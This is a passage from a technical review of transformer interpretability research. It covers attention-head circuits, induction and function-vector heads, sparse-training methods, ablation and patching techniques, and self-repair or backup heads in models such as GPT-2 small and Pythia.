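In the larger models, duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current token, also contribute to the first step, but the algorithm is otherwise much the same. To measure this, the researchers compared the effect of disabling the expected heads at each step with the effect of disabling every component that could have influenced that step. The expected heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the effect, and for more than 70% at the last step. This is good evidence that these models share the main steps, though other heads could still be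 doing something different.

The heads that carry out the steps were less stable. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped after 30 billion. Head 5.9, which continues sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", lost this function late in training as head 11.0 took it over. The model's performance stayed about the same. A description of the algorithm can therefore remain correct while a list of which head does what goes out of date. (In the larger models, circuits tended to change less during training.)

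Larger models also used more components for the same task. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.9 for the task with years, 0.72 for both the Mary and John sentences and verb agreement, and 0.6 for choosing a pronoun. These figures come from six models at most, and with six points a correlation of 0.72 could easily be due to chance. They also don't show how fast circuits grow. Still, all four are positive, which suggests that there are more attention patterns to examine in a larger model, even when its algorithm is familiar.

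Tigges and colleagues caution that they tested one family of models on tasks that small models can do. A harder task may allow a greater variety of algorithms, and large models may not all use the same one. The largest model in which they searched for circuits is one twenty-fifth the size of Chinchilla.

### Induction heads and learning from examples

Induction heads are the clearest case of a legible pattern that survives in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt tested all 12 of their models on repeated random tokens and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that induction would copy, which appears as a diagonal stripe in the attention pattern. The scores were similar from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, though the highest score in a model rose slightly with size and the average of the top 2% of heads fell slightly.

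The stripe's implications for the rest of the model did change. Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt without further training. Suppose a prompt contains "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" and the right continuation is "small". Copying an earlier token can't produce "small" because it hasn't appeared yet.

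Other researchers had found heads that seem better suited to such tasks. These function-vector heads write a vector that represents the task, such as "give the opposite". To find them, Yin and Steinhardt averaged a head's output over many prompts for one task. They then took new prompts, shuffled the answers in the examples to hide the task, and inserted the average. The more this raised the probability of the right answer, the higher the head's function-vector score.

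Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly different heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. But the scores are related. In most models, a typical function-vector head scored higher on induction than about 90% of all heads.

Disabling induction heads can give misleading results because some of them are also function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of the strongest induction heads with their averages, the models became worse at learning from examples. But when they spared the top function-vector heads, disabling the remaining induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads that were not induction heads still did a lot of harm in these models. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

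Someone who learned the role of induction heads from the 70-million-parameter model would therefore be wrong about the larger ones, even though the attention patterns look the same. But the small model is a rough baseline, because its function-vector scores were very low and it has only 48 heads, which makes its top 2% a single head. In the other models, function-vector scores showed no clear trend with size, so they don't explain why function-vector heads became more important.

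Yin and Steinhardt think that a change in the definition of in-context learning explains more of the disagreement than model size does. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Induction heads still help a large model predict long texts, but they contribute little of their own to tasks like finding opposites.

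Heads can also change roles during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but the researchers saw no function-vector heads become induction heads. They suggest that induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

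Alternatively, these heads may still do induction alongside other jobs, so their patterns have become more varied and the stripe has weakened. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely because function-vector heads with low induction scores also matter a great deal.

### What a controlled comparison would need

None of the studies of Chinchilla, Claude or Pythia measured how legibility changes with scale under controlled conditions. Lieberum and colleagues had no smaller model that could do the task. Lindsey and colleagues estimated a success rate for one model. Tigges and colleagues measured circuit size, and Yin and Steinhardt measured one known pattern and the effects of removing heads. Singh scores 21 attention methods for interpretability, but the scores are one person's estimates and mostly reflect which tools exist for each method.

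In a controlled study, researchers would train models that differ in only one respect, such as depth, until the models perform a task equally well. People would then try to infer each model's algorithm from its attention patterns, and the researchers would check their answers with interventions. The researchers would need to train each model several times, because the bracket models of Wen and colleagues learned different patterns from different random starts.

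### Training with few weights

Legibility may depend less on size than on what training rewards. Ordinary training rewards good predictions, whether or not the mechanism behind them is simple. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI in which most weights had to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, which left about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models.

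The models learned from Python code. To measure how readable they were, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its error below a fixed level, then counted the remaining connections. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well.

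Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and examined them by hand, spending about a day on each. In the circuit for closing a string, one neuron in the first MLP detects quotation marks and another records whether they are single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and single channels of the heads and the residual stream) and 9 connections.

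The parts of a circuit also have connections that the task doesn't use, which a person would have to sort through to find the circuit without knowing the task:

| Task | Main parts the researchers interpreted | All connections to those parts |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons and 2 channels of one head | 41 |
| Tracking whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 channels of two heads | 100 |
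| Closing a flat or nested list | 6 channels | 283 |

The list circuit shows that a readable model can still have uninformative attention maps. Its first head attends equally to everything and averages a signal that is active at opening brackets. The second head attends to a sink unless this average is high enough. When it is, the model predicts two closing brackets. On a map, the first head looks as if it does nothing specific, and the second looks inactive most of the time. Gao and colleagues understood the circuit by following its few weights.

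If the model averages a signal that is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20. The model should therefore misclassify a long nested list as flat, and in tests it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same error, which is some evidence that they also rely on an average.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues could not scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable, and do not expect them ever to match the best dense models. Barez and colleagues likewise list unstable training and poor scaling as the method's main limitations.

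Within that range, larger models were easier to interpret. Widening a model while keeping the same number of layers and non-zero weights improved its predictions of code and made its circuits smaller. Removing more weights from a model of fixed width also made its circuits smaller, but worsened its predictions. Of all these studies, this one comes closest to a controlled scaling curve, but it measures the size of circuits in sparse models, not how well people can read attention patterns.

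*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) follows up on this work by looking at single weights. A substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models could be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70M.

To learn about dense models, Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate between its activations and those of a dense model. They changed the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type from double to single, then used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. Both tests used a dense model with only four layers, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

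### Training with few attention links

Draye and colleagues made attention itself sparse, and did so after ordinary training. Their method adds a gate to every link between two positions. The gate g_ij is either 0 or 1, and it multiplies the weight that the softmax gives:

A_ij = g_ij · softmax(QKᵀ/√d)_ij

The probability that a gate is open depends on the dot product of the query and the key. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's prediction error near a chosen target.

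| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of training texts, in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Links still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |

Draye and colleagues describe this as keeping the original performance, but the targets allow perplexity to rise by about 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo. That is still very small compared with the performance loss from weight sparsity, and the method works on a much larger model.

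If the percentages refer to the links a left-to-right head can use, an average head has about 5 open links in GPT-2 on a 64-token text and about 580 in OLMo on a 512-token text. The percentages alone make the larger model look almost as easy to read as the smaller one. Most of the difference in counts comes from text length, and both texts are much shorter than those people now give to language models.

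With so few links, most rows of a GPT-2 head's map are blank. The gates act after the softmax, so a row no longer has to sum to 1, and a blank row means that the head moved nothing.

The circuits also became simpler. The sparse models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components to account for at least 90% of their preference for the right answer. On a task that involved copying a sequence of letters, the few heads that GPT-2 still needed had the induction pattern. Sparse attention also left fewer heads responsible for each edge of an attribution graph, which makes it easier to explain why the edge exists.

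However, these circuits are in the retrained model. The original may have spread the same work over many heads before retraining concentrated it in a few. Draye and colleagues conclude that much of a transformer's attention is redundant, and the small rise in loss supports this. But to learn how the original model copied letters, researchers would have to test the same heads in that model.

### Readable values

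Another approach, from 2026, changes the value vectors instead of the attention weights. It passes each component of a head's value vector through a sigmoid, which limits it to between 0 and 1, so the component can act as a detector for some property of the token. Training also encourages each detector to be active rarely and to stay close to 0 or 1.

In five model designs with 125 million parameters, between 44% and 62% of the value components became clear, selective detectors. The models predicted text about as well as ordinary models of the same size. A reader can use these detectors to see which properties of a token an attention head picks up, information that attention maps leave out.

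But the head's output matrix remains unrestricted, because restricting it too made the detectors less selective. A person who knows what every component detects would still have to work out what the head writes in response and why it attended to that token.

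## What removing or replacing a head's output shows

Nobody trained the language models in common use to have readable attention, so researchers who want to know what a head contributes usually have to change its output and see what the model does. The result depends on what they replace the output with.

### Three ways to remove a head

Suppose that at the last position of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a head writes 5 units of "a name comes next" and 2 units of "Mary rather than John". The 5 units are the same for every sentence of this kind, while the 2 units become −2 when the answer is John.

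| Method | What replaces the output | "A name comes next" | "Mary rather than John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 5 | 2 |
| Zero ablation | zeros | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | the average over many such sentences | 5 | 0 |
| Resample ablation | the output on a sentence whose answer is John | 5 | −2 |

Zero ablation tests how the model performs without any output from the head. But Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant. If the model gets worse because it has lost the 5 units, we learn nothing about how it chooses between the names.

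Zero ablation also tends to shorten the residual stream vector, and the normalisation step before the output then scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head most strongly favoured the right answer. Zero ablation increased the scaling on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%.

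Mean ablation tests what the model loses when the head's output no longer varies with the input, so the result depends on which inputs go into the average. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names. If they had used sentences like the one above, the average would still have contained the information that a name is repeated. The average may also be a vector the head never outputs on any text, and later components may respond to it in unusual ways.

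Resample ablation inserts an output that the head does produce on some text, but that output also carries information from that text. In the table, resample ablation lowers Mary's advantage by 4, although the head contributed only 2. The result varies with the replacement text, so researchers average over several texts. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used 15 for each prompt.

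### The recovered fraction

Activation patching from a corrupted run into a clean one, the test of necessity, is resample ablation with a carefully chosen replacement text. Researchers often report results in the other direction, the test of sufficiency, as a recovered fraction:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose we measure Mary's logit minus John's. The difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in a corrupted run where Mary gives the drink. If copying one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the difference to 1.5, the recovered fraction is (1.5 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 0.75.

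A high fraction can be misleading. A patch that only destroyed the model's preference between the names would bring the difference to 0, and the fraction would be 0.5. We can avoid this by having a third person give the drink in the corrupted sentence, so that the model has little preference between the names before the patch. The corrupted difference is then about 0, and a patch that only destroys the preference gives a fraction of about 0.

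As in Towell's lookup experiment, patching can't explain anything that is the same in both runs. This can be useful because it lets researchers study how the model picks a name without first explaining how it predicts that a name comes next. But patching also gives the later layers a mixture of two texts, which may be unlike anything they receive in normal use.

### Paths and links

Replacing a head's output changes the input to every later component. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to change it only for chosen receivers, such as the queries of one later head. The method takes four runs:

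1. Run the model on an altered sentence and record every head's output.
2. Do the same with the original sentence.
3. Run the original again, with the sending head's output from the altered sentence and all other heads fixed at their original outputs. Let the MLPs respond, and record the input that the receiver would get.
4. Run the original once more, giving the receiver this recorded input and letting everything after it respond.

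This method shows whether one head affects another without going through a third head. An effect that passes through an MLP still counts as direct. The method can miss an effect that appears only when two sending heads change together.

Another intervention blocks attention between chosen positions in chosen layers, using the same masking that hides later positions in models that generate text. This tests whether information has to move directly between those positions in those layers.

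Blocking one link strengthens the others in its row. If a head has weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and we block the first link, the other two become 0.75 and 0.25. The head may then bring in more unrelated content. If blocking has no effect, the information may still have travelled through a third position or in another layer.

### Why single-head effects need not add up

Suppose a model scores 1 when it performs a task and 0 when it fails, and two heads, A and B, are involved.

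| Experiment | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing A | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from removing B | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from restoring A alone in a corrupted run | 1 | 0 |

If either of two heads is enough for the task, removing them one at a time makes both look irrelevant. If both are needed, each looks responsible for the whole task, and their measured effects add up to twice the performance the model can lose. Patching in both directions shows that each head is sufficient but not necessary in the first case, and necessary but not sufficient in the second.

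*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures this interaction by subtracting the two single effects from the joint effect. The result is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 when either head alone is enough and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 when both are needed. Larger groups can have interactions that don't appear in any pair, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads have too many subsets to test them all. Kadem and Zheng note that a common framework for testing explanations assumes that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present, which is often false in neural networks.

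When two heads can do the same job, both may be active at once, or one may become active only when the other fails. Researchers found the second arrangement by accident in GPT-2 small.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues wanted to explain how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. The right name is the indirect object of "gave", so they called the task indirect object identification. They generated sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one in 99.3% of the sentences, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

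"Interpretability in the Wild" began at the output and worked backwards. For each head, it used path patching to replace the head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names. Replacing the contributions of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head) greatly reduced the model's preference for the right name.

On average, these three heads put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", which suggests that they copy her name. To test this, the researchers passed the vectors at various names through each head's OV circuit and converted the results to logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called the three heads name movers.

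Replacing heads 10.7 and 11.10 instead strengthened the preference for "Mary". These heads also attend to "Mary", but their OV circuits lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that the heads keep the model from being too confident when it might be wrong.

To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John", the researchers applied path patching to the name movers' queries. They found four heads, called S-inhibition heads, that attend from the last position to the second "John". When the researchers replaced what these heads sent to the name movers, the name movers attended more to the first "John".

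S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers to avoid the name "John" or to avoid the place where "John" first appeared. The researchers separated the two by patching in outputs from sentences with different names, a different order, or both. The logit difference came out at about

2.31·p + 0.99·t

where p is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and t is the same for the name, or 0 if the name is unrelated. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. With both reversed, the model prefers "John".

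One more step back, into the values of the S-inhibition heads, led to heads that detect the repetition. The complete circuit has 26 heads:

| Class | Heads | Role in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Label "went" as coming after "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" |
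| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly copy names after the name movers are removed |

An induction head's attention from the second "John" to "went" correctly shows the matching step, but not what the model does with the result. A reader would expect the head to predict "went", but in this circuit the S-inhibition heads use its output to find where the first "John" was. Patching the induction and duplicate-token heads with outputs from sentences that reversed the position information had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads directly. Using outputs from sentences that changed the names but not their positions had less than 8%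 of that effect.

### Backup heads, and tests of the whole circuit

The researchers then removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now contributed more to the right answer, and the negative name movers counted against it less. One of them, 10.7, began to count in its favor.

Wang and colleagues picked the eight strongest heads that were not already in another class and called them backup name movers. Four of them behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two attend mainly to "John". The researchers admit that their cutoff for including a head was arbitrary.

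"Interpretability in the Wild" tested the whole circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output. The remaining 26 heads kept 87% of the original logit difference. But a smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads came even closer to the full model, so a good match doesn't show that a circuit is complete.

A stricter test removes the same heads K from the circuit C and from the full model M, and compares the logit differences F:

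|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If the circuit contains everything the model uses, this number should be small for every K. It was small when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads. When they chose heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. The sets that produced such large gaps mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The circuit therefore explains the main steps well but does not describe the model completely.

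The paper also doesn't explain what the MLPs after the first one do. Removing any one of them left the model performing well, but removing all of them made it fail, which is the "either is enough" problem again.

The researchers also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model picks the name that isn't repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was only 0.4%. These results support the account, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

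### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. They called this behaviour the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrows its severed heads.

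They compared two measures of a component's importance. The direct effect is what the component's output adds directly to a token's logit while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the component is ablated and the rest of the model can respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a component should also disrupt the parts that depend on it.

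The researchers used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and ablated whole attention layers rather than single heads. When they ablated middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Later layers compensated for the ablation in two ways. A later attention layer sometimes added more to the answer than it had before, and late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top-ranked token, lowered it less. The attention response mattered more after ablations in early layers. After an ablation in layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs.

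In the second response, a later component stops cancelling part of the removed component's effect, and nothing takes over the removed component's function. Suppose an attention layer adds 1 to a logit, which causes an MLP to subtract 0.7. Removing the attention layer also removes the MLP's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, which is what the two components contributed together in the intact model. This looks like a repair only if we expected the logit to fall by 1.

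### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect after removing only one head, using a million tokens of ordinary text for several of their models. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

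Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, in models of several sizes and families. On average, the repair was rarely complete, and it varied widely from token to token. Sometimes removing a head made the model predict the right token more strongly.

Part of the effect comes from the final normalisation step. If removing a head makes this step multiply everything else by r, the logit changes by

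(r − 1)·logit + r·(change in direct effect)

With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and r = 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scaling hides more than half of the head's direct effect, even though no other head or MLP responds. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation typically offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this figure as rough because they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to get a usable average.

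Much of the rest often came from a few MLP neurons that stopped opposing the removed head. In Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons differed between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

The backup name movers also copy names on some ordinary text when nothing has been removed, so "backup" describes their behaviour on one set of sentences rather than a permanent role. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same task, and that the first one does it and signals that it is done. They call this speculative, and note that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to have such replacements.

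### Whether other heads take over or stop resisting

Gong and colleagues give the clearest evidence that heads in GPT-2 small change what they do after other heads are removed. On their sentences, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects.

They then fixed a set of likely backup heads at their normal outputs, so that these outputs could not change when the name movers were missing. The logit difference fell sharply. The compensation therefore depended on changes in these heads' outputs, not only on the normalisation step.

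Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by measuring how much a head's ablation effect grows when the name movers are removed. This measure ranked a known backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score that used only the intact model. They prove that a fully inactive backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in those intact-model scores. When they instead removed other groups of three heads, with similar damage to the model, the method no longer found the backups.

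Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that anything switches on. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict, and changed these neurons' signal gradually instead of deleting it. The contribution of a later component r roughly followed a straight line:

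contribution = own + γ·λ

Here λ is the strength of the signal, with 1 as its normal value, 0 as neutral and −1 as the value for the opposite verdict. The term "own" is what r contributes when the signal is neutral. They call a component with negative γ a counterweight because it opposes the signal. If own is −0.5 and γ is −1.5, the component contributes −2 in the intact model and −0.5 when the signal is neutral. On this view, ablation only removes opposition that was already present in the intact model.

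Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. The components were chosen because they write words for true or false, so the proportion may be different elsewhere. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

The straight line is evidence against a component switching on at a single threshold. But the researchers fitted it to averages over many prompts, and averaging sudden switches at different values of λ can also produce a nearly straight line. A negative slope doesn't by itself show that a head works against the right answer. With own = 2 and γ = −1.8, a head contributes 0.2 normally and 2 when the signal is neutral, as we would expect of a backup.

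Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that even without ablation, adjacent layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven model families, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they changed how strongly one layer contributed, the next adjusted its correction. Some apparent repair after ablation could therefore be normal correction that weakens when there is less to correct. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern between adjacent layers, so it can't explain the first known backup heads.

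Both processes may occur in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, from Pythia-410M one at a time. As more heads were removed, backup heads contributed more and the heads that suppress copied tokens did so less. By the tenth removal, the suppression was almost gone.

Another part of the experiment cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads. The suppression heads responded, but the backup heads did not. The backup heads apparently react to some wider change in the model, not just to missing input from the heads they replace.

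The rival accounts agree that a small ablation effect doesn't show that a head is unimportant. They disagree about what the other components were doing before the ablation. It is still unclear why training produces models that compensate for damage that never occurs in normal use.

### Metrics, corrupted inputs and circuit scores

The result of an intervention also depends on what the researchers measure. A logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John", but GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, because other words were plausible too. A head that raises the logits of all names equally would increase the probability of "Mary" without changing the logit difference, so it would appear important only if the researchers measured probability.

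Patching results depend just as much on the corrupted input. If the corrupted sentence contains three different names, a head whose output indicates that some name is repeated will have different outputs in the clean and corrupted runs, so patching can reveal it. But if the corrupted sentence repeats "Mary" instead of "John", the head's output may be the same in both runs. Patching it then changes nothing, even though the model may need that output in both.

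Scores for whole circuits depend on all these choices. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that the scores were highly sensitive to apparently minor details of the ablation, and concluded that a score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit. For example, the 87% for the indirect-object circuit is specific to mean ablation of heads at particular positions, with averages taken within each template.

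How scores are averaged across prompts can also change the result. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 1 and 5 on two prompts, and the circuit alone has 2 and 3. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 5/6, or 83%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt, 200% and 60%, gives 130%.

### The subspace illusion

Researchers often patch only one direction of an activation to find where the model stores a piece of information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a direction can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to carry the information.

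For example, an activation might have two components, x and y. The value of x is 1 when the answer is Mary and −1 when it is John, but x has no effect on the rest of the model. Changing y does affect the output, but y is 0 on every normal input, so it carries no information about the answer.

Suppose we patch the diagonal direction, halfway between x and y, from a Mary run into a John run. The activation in the John run is (−1, 0). Matching the Mary run along the diagonal means adding (1, 1), which gives (0, 1). This raises y from 0 to 1, which changes the output, so the diagonal appears to carry the answer. If we patch the whole activation instead, it becomes (1, 0), y stays at 0 and the output doesn't change.

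This is a particular risk when researchers use an optimiser to search for the direction with the largest effect, because the optimiser can find such combinations. Makelov and colleagues reported examples in real language models, including one on the indirect-object task.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Zhengxuan Wu and others argued that even good explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the examples from real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

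The reply doesn't affect the arithmetic above, which shows that the illusion is possible. The disagreement is about how often it occurs and what should count as an illusion. Patching the whole activation is a useful check. If patching one direction has a large effect but patching the whole activation has none, the claim about that direction needs further evidence. The check isn't conclusive, because other parts of the activation might cancel a real effect.

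### Attention weights and interventions in the same model

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) compared attention weights with several interventions on Laya, a 421-million-parameter encoder that answers multiple-choice questions. Each option has a short name and a one-sentence description, and the model calculates each option's score at a marker token in front of it.

The descriptions are supposed to determine the answer. To test this, the researchers moved each name to another option's description. Their main fine-tuned version of Laya then chose the correct option's original name, now attached to a wrong description, on 58.8% of 951 questions and on 66.9% of the 320-question sample used for the interventions.

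They first blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28. Errors of this kind fell from 66.9% to 16.2%, while accuracy with the names in their original places hardly changed, from 90.3% to 90.0%. Blocking other links, such as those from the markers to the question, had little effect, so the improvement probably did not come merely from disturbing the attention weights.

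Patching pointed to the same layers. The researchers copied activations from runs with the original names into runs with the names moved, and measured how much of the right option's lead returned. On the two sets of questions they had used to select components, the recovered fractions were:

| Activations copied | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
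| Names | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.17 |

Before the markers read the names, correcting the names fixes the answer. Afterwards, it is the markers that need correcting.

Attention weights indicated fairly well which layers were involved. Across 13 groups of four layers, the average attention from markers to names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking that attention. The groups overlapped, so this is weaker evidence than 13 independent measurements would be.

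Among the 448 individual heads, the correlation between attention to the names and the effect of ablation was 0.01. This is not quite comparable with the correlation for groups of layers, where the researchers blocked only the links from markers to names. For single heads, they replaced the entire output at every position, including anything else the head did. Blocking the marker-to-name links in one head at a time would show whether attention really predicts a head's effect so poorly.

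Removing or replacing any single head's output changed the error rate by at most 8.8 percentage points. On two sets of questions not used to choose the heads, removing the 20 most influential heads lowered the error rate only from 75% to 65%. Removing 80 lowered it to 29.4%, but accuracy with the original names fell to 41.9%. Blocking a specific kind of link in four layers worked far better, with almost no harm.

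Khan and colleagues also trained a version of Laya on examples with changed names, and it followed the misplaced name only 10.9% of the time. When they blocked the markers from reading the descriptions, models trained this way followed the names 56% to 58% of the time. The route from the names was still there, but the descriptions had been outweighing it, so the model had seemed from its outputs to have mostly stopped relying on names.

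The study covers only one architecture and synthetic questions. Laya also reads in both directions, unlike models that generate text. The researchers wrote down predictions before running the experiments, and nine of the 12 they could score were wrong, including the prediction that the model would read the names in its first third.

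## The evidence needed before a head is given a role

Calling a head a "name mover" or an "answer-selection head" implies several claims that need separate evidence. Suppose we train a model on Towell's task, which is to return the memory bit at a given address, and call one of its heads the lookup head. The table splits this label into eight claims and gives the strongest wording that each kind of evidence supports.

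| Claim | Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|---|
| It attends as described | Attention weights on many inputs | "The head attends to the addressed cell" |
| Its output affects the answer | Altering the output changes the answer | "The head influences the answer" |
| The answer needs it | The model fails without it | "The model needs this head on these inputs" |
| Restoring it repairs the answer | Putting back its normal output undoes damage | "The output carries something the answer depends on" |
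| Other heads don't do the same | Similar heads, chosen at random, have smaller effects | "The effect is specific to this head" |
| Its weights explain it | The QK circuit matches addresses and the OV circuit copies bits | "The head finds the cell by its address and copies the bit" |
| The description holds on ordinary inputs | Tests on inputs that nobody chose to suit the description | "This is mainly what the head does" |
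| It predicts new cases | Predictions made before a test come true | "This is the lookup head" |

The last wording requires most of the other evidence as well. But a head can have a role without passing every test. A head may do the lookup even though the model doesn't need that head, because a backup takes over when it is removed. The model can also need a head that has nothing to do with the lookup, such as one that adds a constant vector that later layers rely on.

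### Comparing chosen heads with random ones

*CARAT* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a 27-billion-parameter language model reasons about crystal structures or copies answers from its input. In one type of question, the model must name the most common element among the neighbours of an atomic site. The input links that site to an equivalent one and lists the equivalent site's neighbours.

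The researchers measured attention to find heads that read the link. Five heads in layers 39 to 47 of 64 stood out. Depending on the head, part of the link was among the eight most-attended positions in 75% to 99% of cases.

They then removed all five heads on 341 questions that the model had answered correctly. Accuracy fell by 4.69 percentage points, or 16 questions (95% confidence interval 2.64 to 7.04). Removing five random heads lowered it by at most 2.93 points, or 10 questions. We would expect any disturbance to cause some loss, because the model started with a perfect score on these questions.

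When the researchers repeated the comparison with two more random seeds, the chosen heads did 1.82 points more damage than random ones on average, with an interval from −0.20 to 3.98, which includes zero. They therefore did not claim to have localised the mechanism and called the five heads a candidate circuit.

Changes to the input suggest why the effect was so small. Removing the link's tags lowered the score by only 2.2 points, while removing the tags together with the references to the equivalent site and the list of neighbours lowered it by 45.6. There was only one list to read, so the model could find it without following the link. The heads may well have attended to the link on nearly every question even though the answers hardly depended on it.

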